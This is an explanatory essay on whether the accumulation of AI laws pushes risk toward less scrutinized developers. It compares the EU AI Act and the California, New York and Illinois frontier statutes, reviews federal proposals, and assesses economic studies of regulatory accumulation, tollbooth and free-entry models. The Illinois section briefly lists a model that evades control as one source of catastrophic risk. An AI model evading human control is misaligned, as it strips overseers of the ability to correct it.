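# Does cumulative regulatory burden push AI risk toward less scrutinized actors?

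## The claim, its steps and the rules now in force

AI regulation sets what the people who build and sell AI systems must disclose, test or refrain from doing. Before 2024, hardly any European or American law dealt with the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had enacted laws for the companies that train those models, and members of Congress had made three serious proposals. Many more state laws, narrower in scope, applied to AI in hiring, privacy and other fields.

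Most arguments about these laws consider them one at a time, but some critics object to their combined effect. They hold that obligations that look reasonable individually add up to a burden only the largest laboratories can manage, and that the rest of AI development then moves to places and developers nobody watches. Defenders of regulation answer that overlapping rules catch failures that any single rule would miss.

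### The claim as its proponents put it

Richardson and Tanenblatt (2026), in *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, make the case at some length. Both advise clients on regulatory risk at the law firm Dentons. They begin with PerceptIn, a self-driving startup that budgeted $10,000 for compliance and faced a bill of more than $344,000 per deployment project, over twice what it spent on research and development. PerceptIn has since closed. (They give the two facts in sequence and offer no evidence that the first caused the second.)

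The mechanism they propose is the fixed compliance cost, a cost of obeying a rule that doesn't vary with the size of the firm. In many jurisdictions, a three-person team that builds a tool for screening job applicants has the same baseline duties as a company of a thousand, without the revenue or the lawyers. They cite a calculation by Harvard Kennedy School researchers in which a 200 percent increase in fixed compliance costs lowers a startup's operating margin from plus 13 percent to minus 7. If revenue and other costs stay the same, this 20-point drop implies a particular kind of startup, one that already spent 10 percent of its revenue on compliance before the cost tripled.

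Richardson and Tanenblatt conclude from this that state legislators who meant to restrain big technology companies have built "a moat around incumbents", and that the work startups would have done either stops or goes abroad.

Others make similar arguments. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wants a single federal statute instead. An essay in Lawfare warns that early rules may entrench the firms best able to comply and delay or shut out newcomers. Incumbents have occasionally agreed. According to the magazine Reason, Mark Zuckerberg said in 2018 that a company as large as Facebook has the resources to follow additional rules but that a small one just starting might not. O’Keefe and Frazier (2026), who place themselves on opposite sides of the general debate about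 regulating AI, both accept in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that larger firms bear compliance costs more easily than startups do.

None of this is yet a claim about danger. Richardson and Tanenblatt worry about monopoly and about competition with China, and one could grant everything they say while believing that the rules make AI safer. To get from their complaint to the conclusion that regulation pushes risk toward less scrutinized actors takes five premises:

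1. Obligations on AI developers are accumulating.
2. Their joint cost falls unequally, and small developers feel it more than large ones.
3. Some activity therefore concentrates in large laboratories or leaves the rules' reach.
4. Outsiders watch the recipients of the displaced activity less closely, and those recipients are more dangerous per unit of activity.
5. The added risk exceeds the risk that the rules remove.

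The conclusion requires all five steps. If only the first three hold, they support only the claim that the rules harm competition. That may be a good reason to change the rules, but it is a separate concern from AI risk shifting to less scrutinized actors.

### What each premise has to establish

State AI rules are plainly accumulating, but a count of statutes can't show how many of them bind any one developer. Richardson and Tanenblatt report more than 1,200 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which at least 145 became law. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), written for a trade association of technology companies, describes further growth in 2026. But the counts are loose. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* counts 276 enacted state bills, including budgets that fund AI research and bans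 on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A state's research budget imposes no filing requirement on a company that trains language models.

The evidence for unequal cost also has a gap. Every example in the Fortune commentary comes from hiring software, privacy law or self-driving cars. The state laws aimed at catastrophic risk from the most capable models use thresholds of computing power and revenue that exclude the three-person team. Findings from those other areas may carry over to these laws, but someone would need to show how.

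The "or" in the third premise joins two effects that can change risk in opposite directions. Suppose two startups can't afford to comply with a new reporting duty. One sells itself to a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, and its engineers continue their work subject to that company's auditors, regulators and press coverage. The other moves its training to a country with no reporting duty. Both faced the same cost, but the first startup's work is now among the most closely watched in the industry, while the second's is no longer scrutinized. Concentration may still be bad for safety in other ways, since a mistake at a dominant laboratory affects more people, but it doesn't let work escape scrutiny. Evidence that rules favour large laboratories is therefore not evidence that the rules push work toward less scrutinized actors, and if anything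 it is evidence against that. Richardson and Tanenblatt also mention a simpler outcome, that the work stops, which removes any risk it carried along with any good it would have done.

Their own example of where displaced activity goes fits poorly with the safety version of the claim. They name China as the foreign destination, but they concede that Beijing's approach is hardly light-touch and think its attraction is that the rules are uniform. Work that moves there leaves American scrutiny for that of a different regulator, which is worse for the United States in several respects but does not leave the work unwatched. The premise does have unexpected support in California's statute, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). In its findings, the legislature concedes that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant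 catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be necessary. The legislature thus knew that its law left such developers mostly alone, and judged that the danger from them was in the future.

The last premise requires comparing two quantities, and proponents usually supply only one. Richardson and Tanenblatt give figures for the cost of state rules but not for the harm those rules prevent. Without both, an increase in risk among uncovered developers does not rule out a fall in net risk, the total expected harm from all developers after they have responded to the rules.

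### Burden, scrutiny, displacement and thresholds

*Regulatory burden* is the total cost a rule imposes on those it binds. O'Keefe and Frazier divide compliance costs into administrative costs, such as paperwork, and substantive costs, such as re-engineering a product to meet a standard. They also count opportunity cost, the return a firm would have earned by putting the same resources to their best use. If a law requires a yearly safety audit of an AI company, the auditor's fee and the staff hours are administrative costs. If the audit finds a weak safeguard, rebuilding it is a substantive cost, and if that work delays the next model by two months, the lost sales are also part of the burden. *Cumulative burden* is the combined cost of all the rules that bind one developer, which can be more or less than the sum of what each would cost alone.

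*Scrutiny* is the chance that an outsider with power to act, such as a regulator, evaluator, court or journalist, would learn of a dangerous practice. A large laboratory has hundreds of employees who might report the practice, customers who notice odd behaviour and, increasingly, auditors with access to internal documents. Someone who uses a rented server to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter) has none of these. Scrutiny and legal coverage often go together, but either can exist without the other. A developer may file all the required reports with an agency that never reads them, and a famous company attracts journalists even if no statute applies to it.

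*Displacement* is any shift of activity, caused by a rule, from actors the rule covers to actors it does not. It can happen without any company relocating. For example, a law might lead a covered developer to restrict its model's help with security research, and some of its customers might then switch to an open-weight model from an uncovered developer.

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Illinois uses 10^26 arithmetic operations. Legislators like such thresholds because developers can know in advance whether the duty will apply to them, and because computation has served as a rough proxy for capability. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) notes that a threshold that covers too much subjects relatively benign models to unnecessary rules. If the threshold is too narrow, dangerous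 models escape the rules, which is one way a rule can itself create a gap in scrutiny.

### The laws already enacted

Four enacted laws form the core of a frontier developer's legal obligations in Europe and the United States. The table shows the features that determine who each law applies to and how much of a burden it imposes.

| Law | Applies from | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
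|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 10^25 operations for the heavier duties | None | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 10^26 operations | $500 million a year | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 10^26 operations | $500 million a year | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
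| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | 10^26 operations | $500 million a year | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

The EU Act covers smaller developers than the other rules do. Every provider that places a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation, give information to downstream developers who build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The provider of a systemic-risk model must also evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate the risks, report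 serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act sets no minimum revenue, so a company with no sales could have to meet all of these duties.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus. Its main AI proposals were to postpone the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to extend some of the relief for small companies to mid-sized ones. The package would not change the substance of the duties on general-purpose models, so it matters much more to a seller of hiring software than to a frontier developer.

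California's law, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American statute specifically on frontier AI safety. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the law's main requirements as governance frameworks, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A framework is a published document that explains how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), large developers must update theirs every year and also report their risk assessments to the state. Several leading laboratories had already published such documents voluntarily. For them, the law adds the threat of a fine for breaking commitments they had already made, which is a real burden but a much smaller one than writing a safety policy from scratch.

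New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline for incident reports and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois followed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as modelled in significant part on the other two, but notably adding a yearly audit by an independent third party.

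The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sorts developers into tiers. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades control. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and not retaliate against whistleblowers. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within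 24 hours.

A developer with revenue above $500 million has considerably more duties. It must write, publish and follow a framework, send the state a summary of risks from its internal use of its models every three months (or on another reasonable schedule), file a yearly disclosure statement, pay a share of the cost of administering the law, and hire the auditor. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company and is allowed to see unredacted documents. The main penalty clause covers only these large developers. A startup above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold has duties, but the clause sets no fine for breaking them.

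For a large developer, the burden is the expense of compliance work rather than the fines. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company in the large tier.

The state laws impose nothing on developers whose models are trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which includes most startups. They are less clear about developers who modify someone else's model. The Illinois definition counts the computation in the original training run together with any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that a small firm that lightly modifies another developer's very large open-weight model has trained a frontier model, or that only the firm's own computation counts. European guidance is more definite. A firm that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties for the modification if it uses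 more than about a third of the original model's training computation.

Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws amount to the accumulation that critics describe. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and says they have in effect set a national standard, since developers of frontier models operate in those states and everywhere else. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), published the same month about the same statute, sees an addition to "an emerging patchwork". The definitions and main documents match closely enough for one framework to serve in all three states, but the recipients of reports, the deadlines and the audit differ. The expensive part of the work is therefore closer to harmonized and the paperwork closer to a patchwork, though the balance could shift if later states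 copy the existing laws less closely. The three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, according to lawmakers' estimates reported by Dougherty (2026), so a frontier developer can hardly avoid the laws by staying out of those states.

The Illinois Act also makes its duties "cumulative" with those under any other law, but other clauses reduce duplication. A company can put its transparency report inside a document it publishes anyway, local governments in Illinois may not add their own frontier rules, and a developer may satisfy the Act by obeying a federal rule that the state agency has designated as equivalent.

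There is a fair amount of agreement on this general design, except among the critics. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank usually friendly to markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

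### Federal commitments and proposals

No comparable federal statute exists, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are working to deadlines under an accord with the Trump administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, so it adds to the burden only as far as the six companies choose to honour it. It covers only very large companies and puts no direct obligation on small developers.

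*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent verification organizations to test models.

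The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes further than either. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment, hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and allow a federal AI body to require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

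None of the three bills would now override stronger state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have taken precedence over new state laws on third-party audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. A federal law would now add to the state ones, and developers would depend on clauses like the one in Illinois to avoid duplicate requirements. That clause accepts a federal substitute only if it includes, among other things, independent third-party audits substantially equivalent to the state's own. MONITOR and FRONTIER might qualify. Under the SAFE AI Act the government would do the testing itself, and it is unclear whether Illinois would count that as a third-party audit. If it did not, a large developer would undergo federal testing and still have to hire an auditor for Illinois.

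## When many rules cost more than the sum of each

A large developer that goes through federal testing and also hires an auditor for Illinois might pay twice for much the same work, or it might give one set of results to both authorities. Cumulative burden depends on details like this. If several rules together cost the same as the sum of their separate costs, adding up an estimate for each rule gives the total. If they cost more, reviewing each rule on its own will miss the excess, and legislators can pass a series of reasonable rules whose total cost is unreasonable.

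### Duplicate, independent and conflicting rules

Suppose that each of two rules would cost a company $100,000 a year if it were the only one in force.

*Duplicate* rules require the same work. A company can send both states the same document, so the pair costs perhaps $110,000. *Independent* rules require unrelated work, such as a safety audit and a whistleblower hotline, and together they cost $200,000. *Conflicting* rules make each other harder to follow. For example, one state might require chatbot companies to keep conversations for two years, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident, while another requires them to delete conversations after 30 days. Complying with either rule alone takes one change to one system, but complying with both requires running two systems and finding out where each user lives, which might cost $300,000.

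Rules cost more together than the sum of each only when they conflict, but even independent rules can together close a small firm. A startup with $150,000 to spare can comply with either of two $100,000 rules but not both. Legislators who assessed each rule separately would conclude that the startup could afford it.

The safety framework is the clearest duplicate among the AI duties, since one document can meet the requirement in California, New York and Illinois. Much of the analysis behind it also counts towards the EU AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

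Incident reports are mostly duplicates too. A developer investigates an incident once, and if it can report within the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow, it can easily meet California's 15-day deadline. The cost of preparing therefore depends on the shortest deadline, and each longer one adds only a form. The deadlines do create one small conflict, because a company may know little after 72 hours and its report to New York may differ from the one it gives California twelve days later. It would then have to explain the difference, which neither deadline alone would have required.

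Duplicate rules save money only where each authority accepts work done for the other. California will soon designate and oversee independent organizations that verify AI risks, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). A developer that used one of these organizations could, for example, submit that organization's findings to Illinois as the yearly audit. If Illinois accepted them, the developer would pay for one audit; otherwise, it would pay two sets of auditors to read the same documents.

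Conflicts are more likely where states define their terms differently, which happens mostly outside the frontier laws. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The high price of regulating AI*, argues that quick and divergent state laws force companies either to build the most restrictive rules into every product or to release different products in different states. Its example is Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which put duties on the developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". If a second state defined "high-risk" differently, a seller of hiring software would have to classify its product twice.

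But building to the strictest rule everywhere costs much less than making separate releases. A company that does so pays for that rule and little more, so its burden is about what it would have been if the strictest state had acted alone. (Customers in other states can fairly complain that their own legislators never passed the rule, but that is a complaint about democracy, not cumulative cost.) A company has to make separate releases only if no single product can satisfy every state.

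No duty in the four enacted frontier laws obviously forbids what another requires, so complying with all four probably costs a frontier developer somewhat less than the sum of complying with each separately. The argument that rules cost more in combination therefore has to rely on hiring, privacy and consumer law, or on frontier laws that legislators have not yet passed.

### Counting rules

Better evidence on accumulation comes from economists who study whole economies. They first have to measure the stock of rules, and the result depends heavily on what they count.

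The economists John Dawson and John Seater measured regulation by counting pages in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of American federal rules. Page counts are easy to track over long periods, but a page of definitions counts as much as a page of prohibitions.

RegData, a database from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, instead counts words and phrases that create obligations, such as "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited". Software then estimates which industries each part of the regulatory code concerns. If one part contains 200 such words, and the software estimates a 90 percent chance that it concerns airlines and a 5 percent chance that it concerns software firms, RegData adds 180 restrictions to the count for airlines and 10 to the count for software firms.

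Counting restrictions is better than counting pages, but it still gives every restriction the same weight. "A developer shall keep a copy of its framework" counts the same as "a developer shall not release a model without a license". A clause barring local governments from adding their own frontier rules, like the one in Illinois, would raise the count although it lowers the burden. In *No Benefits Allowed*, the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, objects both to treating a word count as a measure of impact and to leaving out what the rules achieve.

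A count of regulatory text would also capture little or none of the cost of informal pressure. In June 2026, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations, but suspending a product is a large cost for the company that sells it.

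The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) instead has an index of product market regulation that scores how far rules restrict competition, through barriers to entry, public ownership and, in some industries, price controls. A rule that closed an industry to newcomers would raise the score sharply, while a hundred safety rules that applied equally to every airline might not change it.

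Statistics Canada's *Regulatory Accumulation, Business Dynamism and Economic Growth in Canada* (2025) compares several of these measures and adds one more, which the consultancy KPMG developed with the Canadian transport ministry. The added measure counts every requirement in federal regulations and assigns each one to an industry using an AI program.

| Measure | What it captures | Change |
|---|---|---|
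| Dawson and Seater, United States | Pages of federal regulation | Up 3.5% a year, 1949–2005 |
| RegData, United States | Restrictive words | Up 1.9% a year, 1970–2021 |
| RegData, Canada | Restrictive words | Up 1.1% a year, 2006–2021 |
| KPMG and Transport Canada | Requirements in federal regulations | Up 2.1% a year, 2006–2021 |
| OECD index, Canadian network industries | Restrictions on competition | Down 13% in total, 2006–2018 |

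The last two rows show opposite trends. The number of federal requirements in Canada grew from about 234,000 in 2006 to 321,000 in 2021, including in the network industries (energy, transport and telecommunications). Over much of the same period, those industries became more open to competition. Statistics Canada explains this using the example of airlines, which now face more rules on safety and customer relations, but the government, which once protected the industry from new entrants, now lets domestic carriers in.

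An industry can therefore become more regulated and easier to enter at the same time. This weakens any argument that the number of AI bills alone will close the market to new companies. The kind of rule matters more than the number. A duty to publish a framework makes entry slightly more expensive, while a licensing requirement like the one in the MONITOR Act could keep a company out altogether.

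### The American estimate and its critics

The best-known estimate of what accumulation costs comes from Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto (2020), in *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations*. They combined RegData with economic data on 22 American industries from 1977 to 2012, and concluded that federal regulation had lowered economic growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year since 1980. If the stock of rules had stayed at its 1980 level, their model predicts, the economy would have been nearly 25 percent larger by 2012. The difference is $4 trillion, or about $13,000 per person. (A 25 percent gap over 32 years works out at about 0.7 points a year, so the two headline figures agree only roughly.)

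The estimate relies on a Schumpeterian growth model, in which growth comes from firms that spend money on better products and processes, and from new firms that enter with their own products. A firm keeps investing as long as it expects the return to exceed the cost. Regulation lowers the return, because compliance takes money and attention and can make the improved product more expensive to sell. The firm then invests less, so its productivity next year is lower than it would have been, and the following year's improvements start from that lower base.

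Coffey and colleagues solved their model to get an equation linking each industry's growth to its regulation and to standard economic data. They fitted the equation to the 35 years of data and then ran it again with regulation frozen at the 1980 level.

The loss here is cumulative over time, because each year's missing growth lowers the base for the next. One very costly rule would compound in the same way. The critics of AI regulation need a different claim, that rules cost more together than separately. The 25 percent figure doesn't show whether that is true, because it only estimates what a large stock of rules costs in total.

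The figure has still been influential. Econbrowser's *A Curiously Non-Quantitative Assessment of Deregulation Effects on Economic Growth* points out that the number the White House Council of Economic Advisers highlighted in its review of the literature on deregulation came from an earlier version of this paper.

Critics object first to the data, since any flaw in counting words carries over into the growth estimate. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Study Brings Trickle Down Illogic to Regulatory Costs Estimates* also disputes the inference that compliance costs lower investment, which in turn lowers GDP. The Regulatory Review's *Considering Cumulative Regulatory Costs in Economic Analysis* (2019) is more favorable. It cites a Congressional Research Service warning about the "conceptual and methodological hurdles" of top-down estimates, but treats the work of Coffey and colleagues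 as an attempt to do better.

Causation is also hard to establish, because trouble in an industry often leads to new rules. The 2008 financial crisis reduced the output of American banks and led Congress to impose many new rules on them. Anyone who compared the number of banking rules with the growth of banking over those years could easily blame the rules for damage the crisis had done. GDP also leaves out much of what regulation is meant to achieve, so a rule that prevents a thousand deaths a year shows up mostly as a cost.

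Estimates of this kind vary enormously with the method. Reason's *You Are $13,000 Poorer Because of Federal Regulations* reports that Dawson and Seater used page counts to estimate that American GDP would have been $53.9 trillion in 2011 if regulation had stayed at its 1949 level, instead of the actual $15.1 trillion. That is more than $170,000 per person, a level no large country has come near, and it is hard to believe that fewer pages of regulation would have produced it.

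Research on American states has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The Cicero Institute's *McLaughlin’s “The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth”* describes a study by Patrick McLaughlin and Wong that found regulation slows growth in the states as well. McLaughlin also co-wrote the 25 percent estimate. The study's data cover only 2021 to 2023, when states were recovering from the pandemic at different speeds.

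### The Canadian estimate

Statistics Canada used tax records from individual firms instead of industry totals. From 2006 to 2019, its sample covers incorporated businesses with at least one employee and includes over four million yearly observations of output growth. The analysis accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as better managers, and leaves out 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic might distort the results.

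In this sample, a 1 percent larger stock of rules goes with output growth that is 0.13 percentage points lower over three years, or 0.044 points a year. The study multiplies the yearly figure by the 39 percent growth in rules between 2006 and 2021 (in log terms, weighted by industry size) and treats the result, 1.7 points, as the total loss of GDP growth over the 15 years. The same method gives losses of 1.3 points in employment growth and 0.4 points in productivity growth. The study notes that its effect on GDP is far smaller than the American study's, and suggests that the American study's industry data could not separate the effects of regulation from differences between firms.

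The 1.7 points may be the yearly loss reached by 2021 rather than the total over 15 years. The equation links a firm's growth to the number of rules in force at the time, so growth should stay lower for as long as that number stays higher. If rules built up steadily, the total loss would be roughly 13 percent of GDP, and the contrast with the American estimate would mostly disappear.

A loss of that size would be very large for a rise in rules of about two percent a year, which suggests that the equation also reflects something other than regulation, possibly a general slowdown. The equation for firm growth includes a measure of the business cycle but no adjustment for each year, so a gradual decline in growth for any reason would look like an effect of the gradual rise in rules. The negative relationship may well be real, but its size is quite uncertain.

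The study estimates that business investment would have been 9 percent higher in 2021 if the stock of rules had stayed at its 2006 level. Nearly all of the reduction comes from firms that invested less per worker rather than firms that stopped investing.

More rules also went with fewer firms opening and fewer closing. The study estimates that accumulation lowers the yearly rate at which new firms appear by 1 percentage point, from a base of about 9 percent. That figure seems to be rounded up, since the study's own coefficient implies about 0.6 points. The study gives the reduction in the closure rate as 0.3 points in one place and 0.5 in another. Fewer closures are not necessarily a benefit, because economists usually take low entry and low exit together as a sign that weaker firms face less pressure from new ones.

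The results by firm size do not clearly support the claim that accumulation favours large companies. The harm to output and employment growth was about 20 percent smaller in small firms, those with fewer than 100 employees, than in large ones. The study's explanation is that large companies have more lines of business and so come under more rules. For investment, however, the harm was about 20 percent larger in small firms. This study alone supports neither side very strongly, but other research on new firms and on compliance costs by firm size gives a fuller picture.

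The study also can't show that rules together cost more than the sum of their individual costs, because its equation assumes that each new rule does less harm than the last. The equation uses the logarithm of the rule count, so a rule added to a stock of 100 has twice the effect of one added to a stock of 200. The study repeats an idea from both American papers, that a rule with net benefits on its own may do net harm when added to a large stock. This could be true of conflicting rules, but the study's method can't test it.

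### The tollbooth argument

McLaughlin has applied his view of accumulation to AI. In *The Regulatory State(s)*, a Hoover Institution podcast episode from October 2026, he discusses what he calls the "50-state tollbooth problem", which is also the subject of an essay, *The Fifty-State Tollbooth Problem for AI*. He compares it to shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany, where boats had to stop and pay at one tollbooth after another. An AI company that sells across the United States may similarly have to satisfy one state after another.

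In economists' standard model of this situation, each boat pays tolls totaling *P*, and the number of boats that sail is *Q* = *a* − *P*, so each extra coin of toll keeps one more boat at home. A ruler who controls the whole river collects *P*(*a* − *P*). If he raises the toll by a coin, he gains a coin from each of the *a* − *P* boats that still sail but loses the toll *P* from the boat that stays home. His revenue is highest when the gain equals the loss, at *P* = *a*/2, where half the boats that would sail without tolls still do.

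Now let *n* lords each control one booth and set tolls independently. If one lord charges *t* and the others charge a total of *T*, he collects *t*(*a* − *t* − *T*), which is largest when *t* = (*a* − *T*)/2. If they all charge the same toll, *T* = (*n* − 1)*t*, so *t* = *a*/(*n* + 1). The total toll is then *na*/(*n* + 1), and only *a*/(*n* + 1) boats sail.

If *a* = 100, a single ruler charges 50, and 50 boats bring in 2,500 coins. Three lords charge 25 each, for a total of 75, and 25 boats bring in 1,875. Shippers pay more per boat, traffic falls to a quarter of its potential instead of half, and the lords together earn less than the single ruler. With fifty booths, the total toll is 98 and two boats sail. Tolls climb this high because each lord, when he raises his own, counts only the money he loses on the boats that stay home and ignores what the other lords lose.

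McLaughlin's comparison is partly right, but it depends on the lords keeping the money. A lord raises his toll to 25 because that maximizes his income. A state collects nothing from the hours a developer's staff spend on a risk assessment, so it doesn't have that reason to raise the burden. Fines and the Illinois administrative charge bring in some money, but too little to change this. Without that incentive, many small burdens need not add up to a ruinous one. If three states each impose a burden of 1 instead of 25, the total is 3 and 97 boats sail.

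Like the lords, states can neglect their effects on each other. If an Illinois rule delays a model by a month, users in all fifty states wait, but Illinois legislators answer only to Illinois voters. They may therefore accept too much delay. But the benefits cross state lines too. If an audit required by Illinois finds a dangerous flaw, the repair also protects people in Ohio, and Illinois legislators have no particular reason to count this in the rule's favour. That pushes them towards too little regulation. The toll model leaves out this second effect, because a toll benefits only the lord who collects it.

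In one respect, the model understates the damage regulation can do. The lords keep the 1,875 coins that shippers pay, but nobody gains the staff time spent on a pointless form. For an equal burden on the traveller, a useless rule therefore does more damage than a toll, and only a rule that prevents harm can justify the time it takes.

The model also assumes that every booth charges the full toll. When states accept the same framework, a developer bears roughly the burden of one state's rules, plus a little more for each additional state. The tollbooth analogy therefore becomes weaker as frontier laws become more alike and states accept each other's paperwork.

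### Regulatory debt

Ramzanali and Lenhart see a different fault in the same measures, a shortage of basic law. They adapt the idea of "technical debt", a term the programmer Ward Cunningham coined in 1992 for the shortcuts programmers accept to ship a product on time. Each new feature built on those shortcuts takes more work than the last, until the team has to stop and rebuild. "Regulatory debt", in their account, builds up when a government applies laws written for other purposes and industries to a new technology instead of passing laws that suit it.

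In its June 2026 interventions, for example, the government used export controls to decide whether an American company could offer its newest models. A company can hardly prepare for this, because no statute says what a model must do to avoid it. Here the theory does give a reason for the total cost to exceed the sum of each rule's cost. When authorities stretch old laws to cover new problems, the laws are likely to overlap in ways nobody planned, and each addition makes the whole set harder to follow.

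Ramzanali and Lenhart make a similar point about proposals for an AI version of FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested one in the summer of 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. But FINRA enforces nearly a century of federal securities law under a government agency's supervision, and an AI equivalent would have no comparable law to enforce. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

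They do not estimate the size of the debt or how much a rebuilt system would save. A new agency could easily become one more layer. It would reduce the burden only if Congress also repealed the measures it was meant to replace, and legislatures tend to find repeal harder than enactment. RegData would count the agency's first rulebook as more accumulation whether or not Congress repealed them.

The disagreement with McLaughlin matters most for predicting what happens if states withdraw their rules without replacing them. On the tollbooth view, fewer rules allow more activity, and the problem shrinks. If Ramzanali and Lenhart are right, officials who have no suitable law will improvise again the next time a model alarms them.

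They also argue that the United States never properly regulated the markets AI depends on, including data brokers, cloud computing, search engines and app stores, and that this left those markets opaque. If so, part of the AI industry's supply chain escaped scrutiny well before any state passed a frontier AI law, so the burden of those laws can't be the reason it did.

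## Whether regulation keeps new firms out

The claim that regulation pushes AI risk toward less scrutinized actors assumes that the cost of complying burdens small developers more than large ones, and that some small developers close or never start as a result. Economists have studied both assumptions in other industries. In theory, fixed costs favour large firms. American studies of new firms have mostly found small effects, but a European privacy law seems to have had a very large one.

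### Fixed costs and the smallest viable firm

Suppose a company sells hiring software and earns $20 a year on each customer after the cost of serving that customer. If complying with a rule costs $100,000 a year regardless of the company's size, the company needs 5,000 customers to cover it. In general, a firm that earns a margin *m* on each unit must sell at least *F*/*m* units to cover a fixed cost *F*. If a second rule costs another $60,000 a year, the minimum rises to 8,000 customers. A company with 6,000 customers could cover the first rule but not both, while for a company with a million customers, the two rules together would take only 16 cents of the $20 it earns on each.

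This calculation holds the margin constant. But when small companies close, the remaining ones face less competition and can charge more, which helps them pay for compliance. Free-entry models take this into account. They assume that new firms keep entering until the last one earns just enough to cover its fixed costs.

A standard version places *L* customers evenly around a circle of length 1. A customer's position represents what she wants from the product, and *n* firms sit at equal distances around the circle. She loses *t* for each unit of distance between what she wants and what she buys. If one firm charges *p* while the others charge *q*, it sells *L*(1/*n* + (*q* − *p*)/*t*) units. When every firm chooses its most profitable price, each earns a margin of *t*/*n* on *L*/*n* units, or *tL*/*n*² before fixed costs. Entry stops when this equals *F*, so

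*n* = √(*tL*/*F*)

The number of firms therefore varies with 1/√*F*, so doubling *F* removes about 29 percent of them. With a million customers, *t* = $100 and *F* = $10,000, the market supports 100 firms. If *F* rises to $20,000, it supports 71, and each sells 41 percent more at a margin of $1.41 instead of $1. Customers pay higher prices, which help the remaining firms cover the higher *F*.

The result depends on how prices respond to the number of rivals. Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019), in *The Failure of Free Entry*, use a model in which firms charge the same percentage markup however many rivals they have. The number of firms in this model is inversely proportional to fixed costs (*F*), so doubling fixed costs halves the number of firms.

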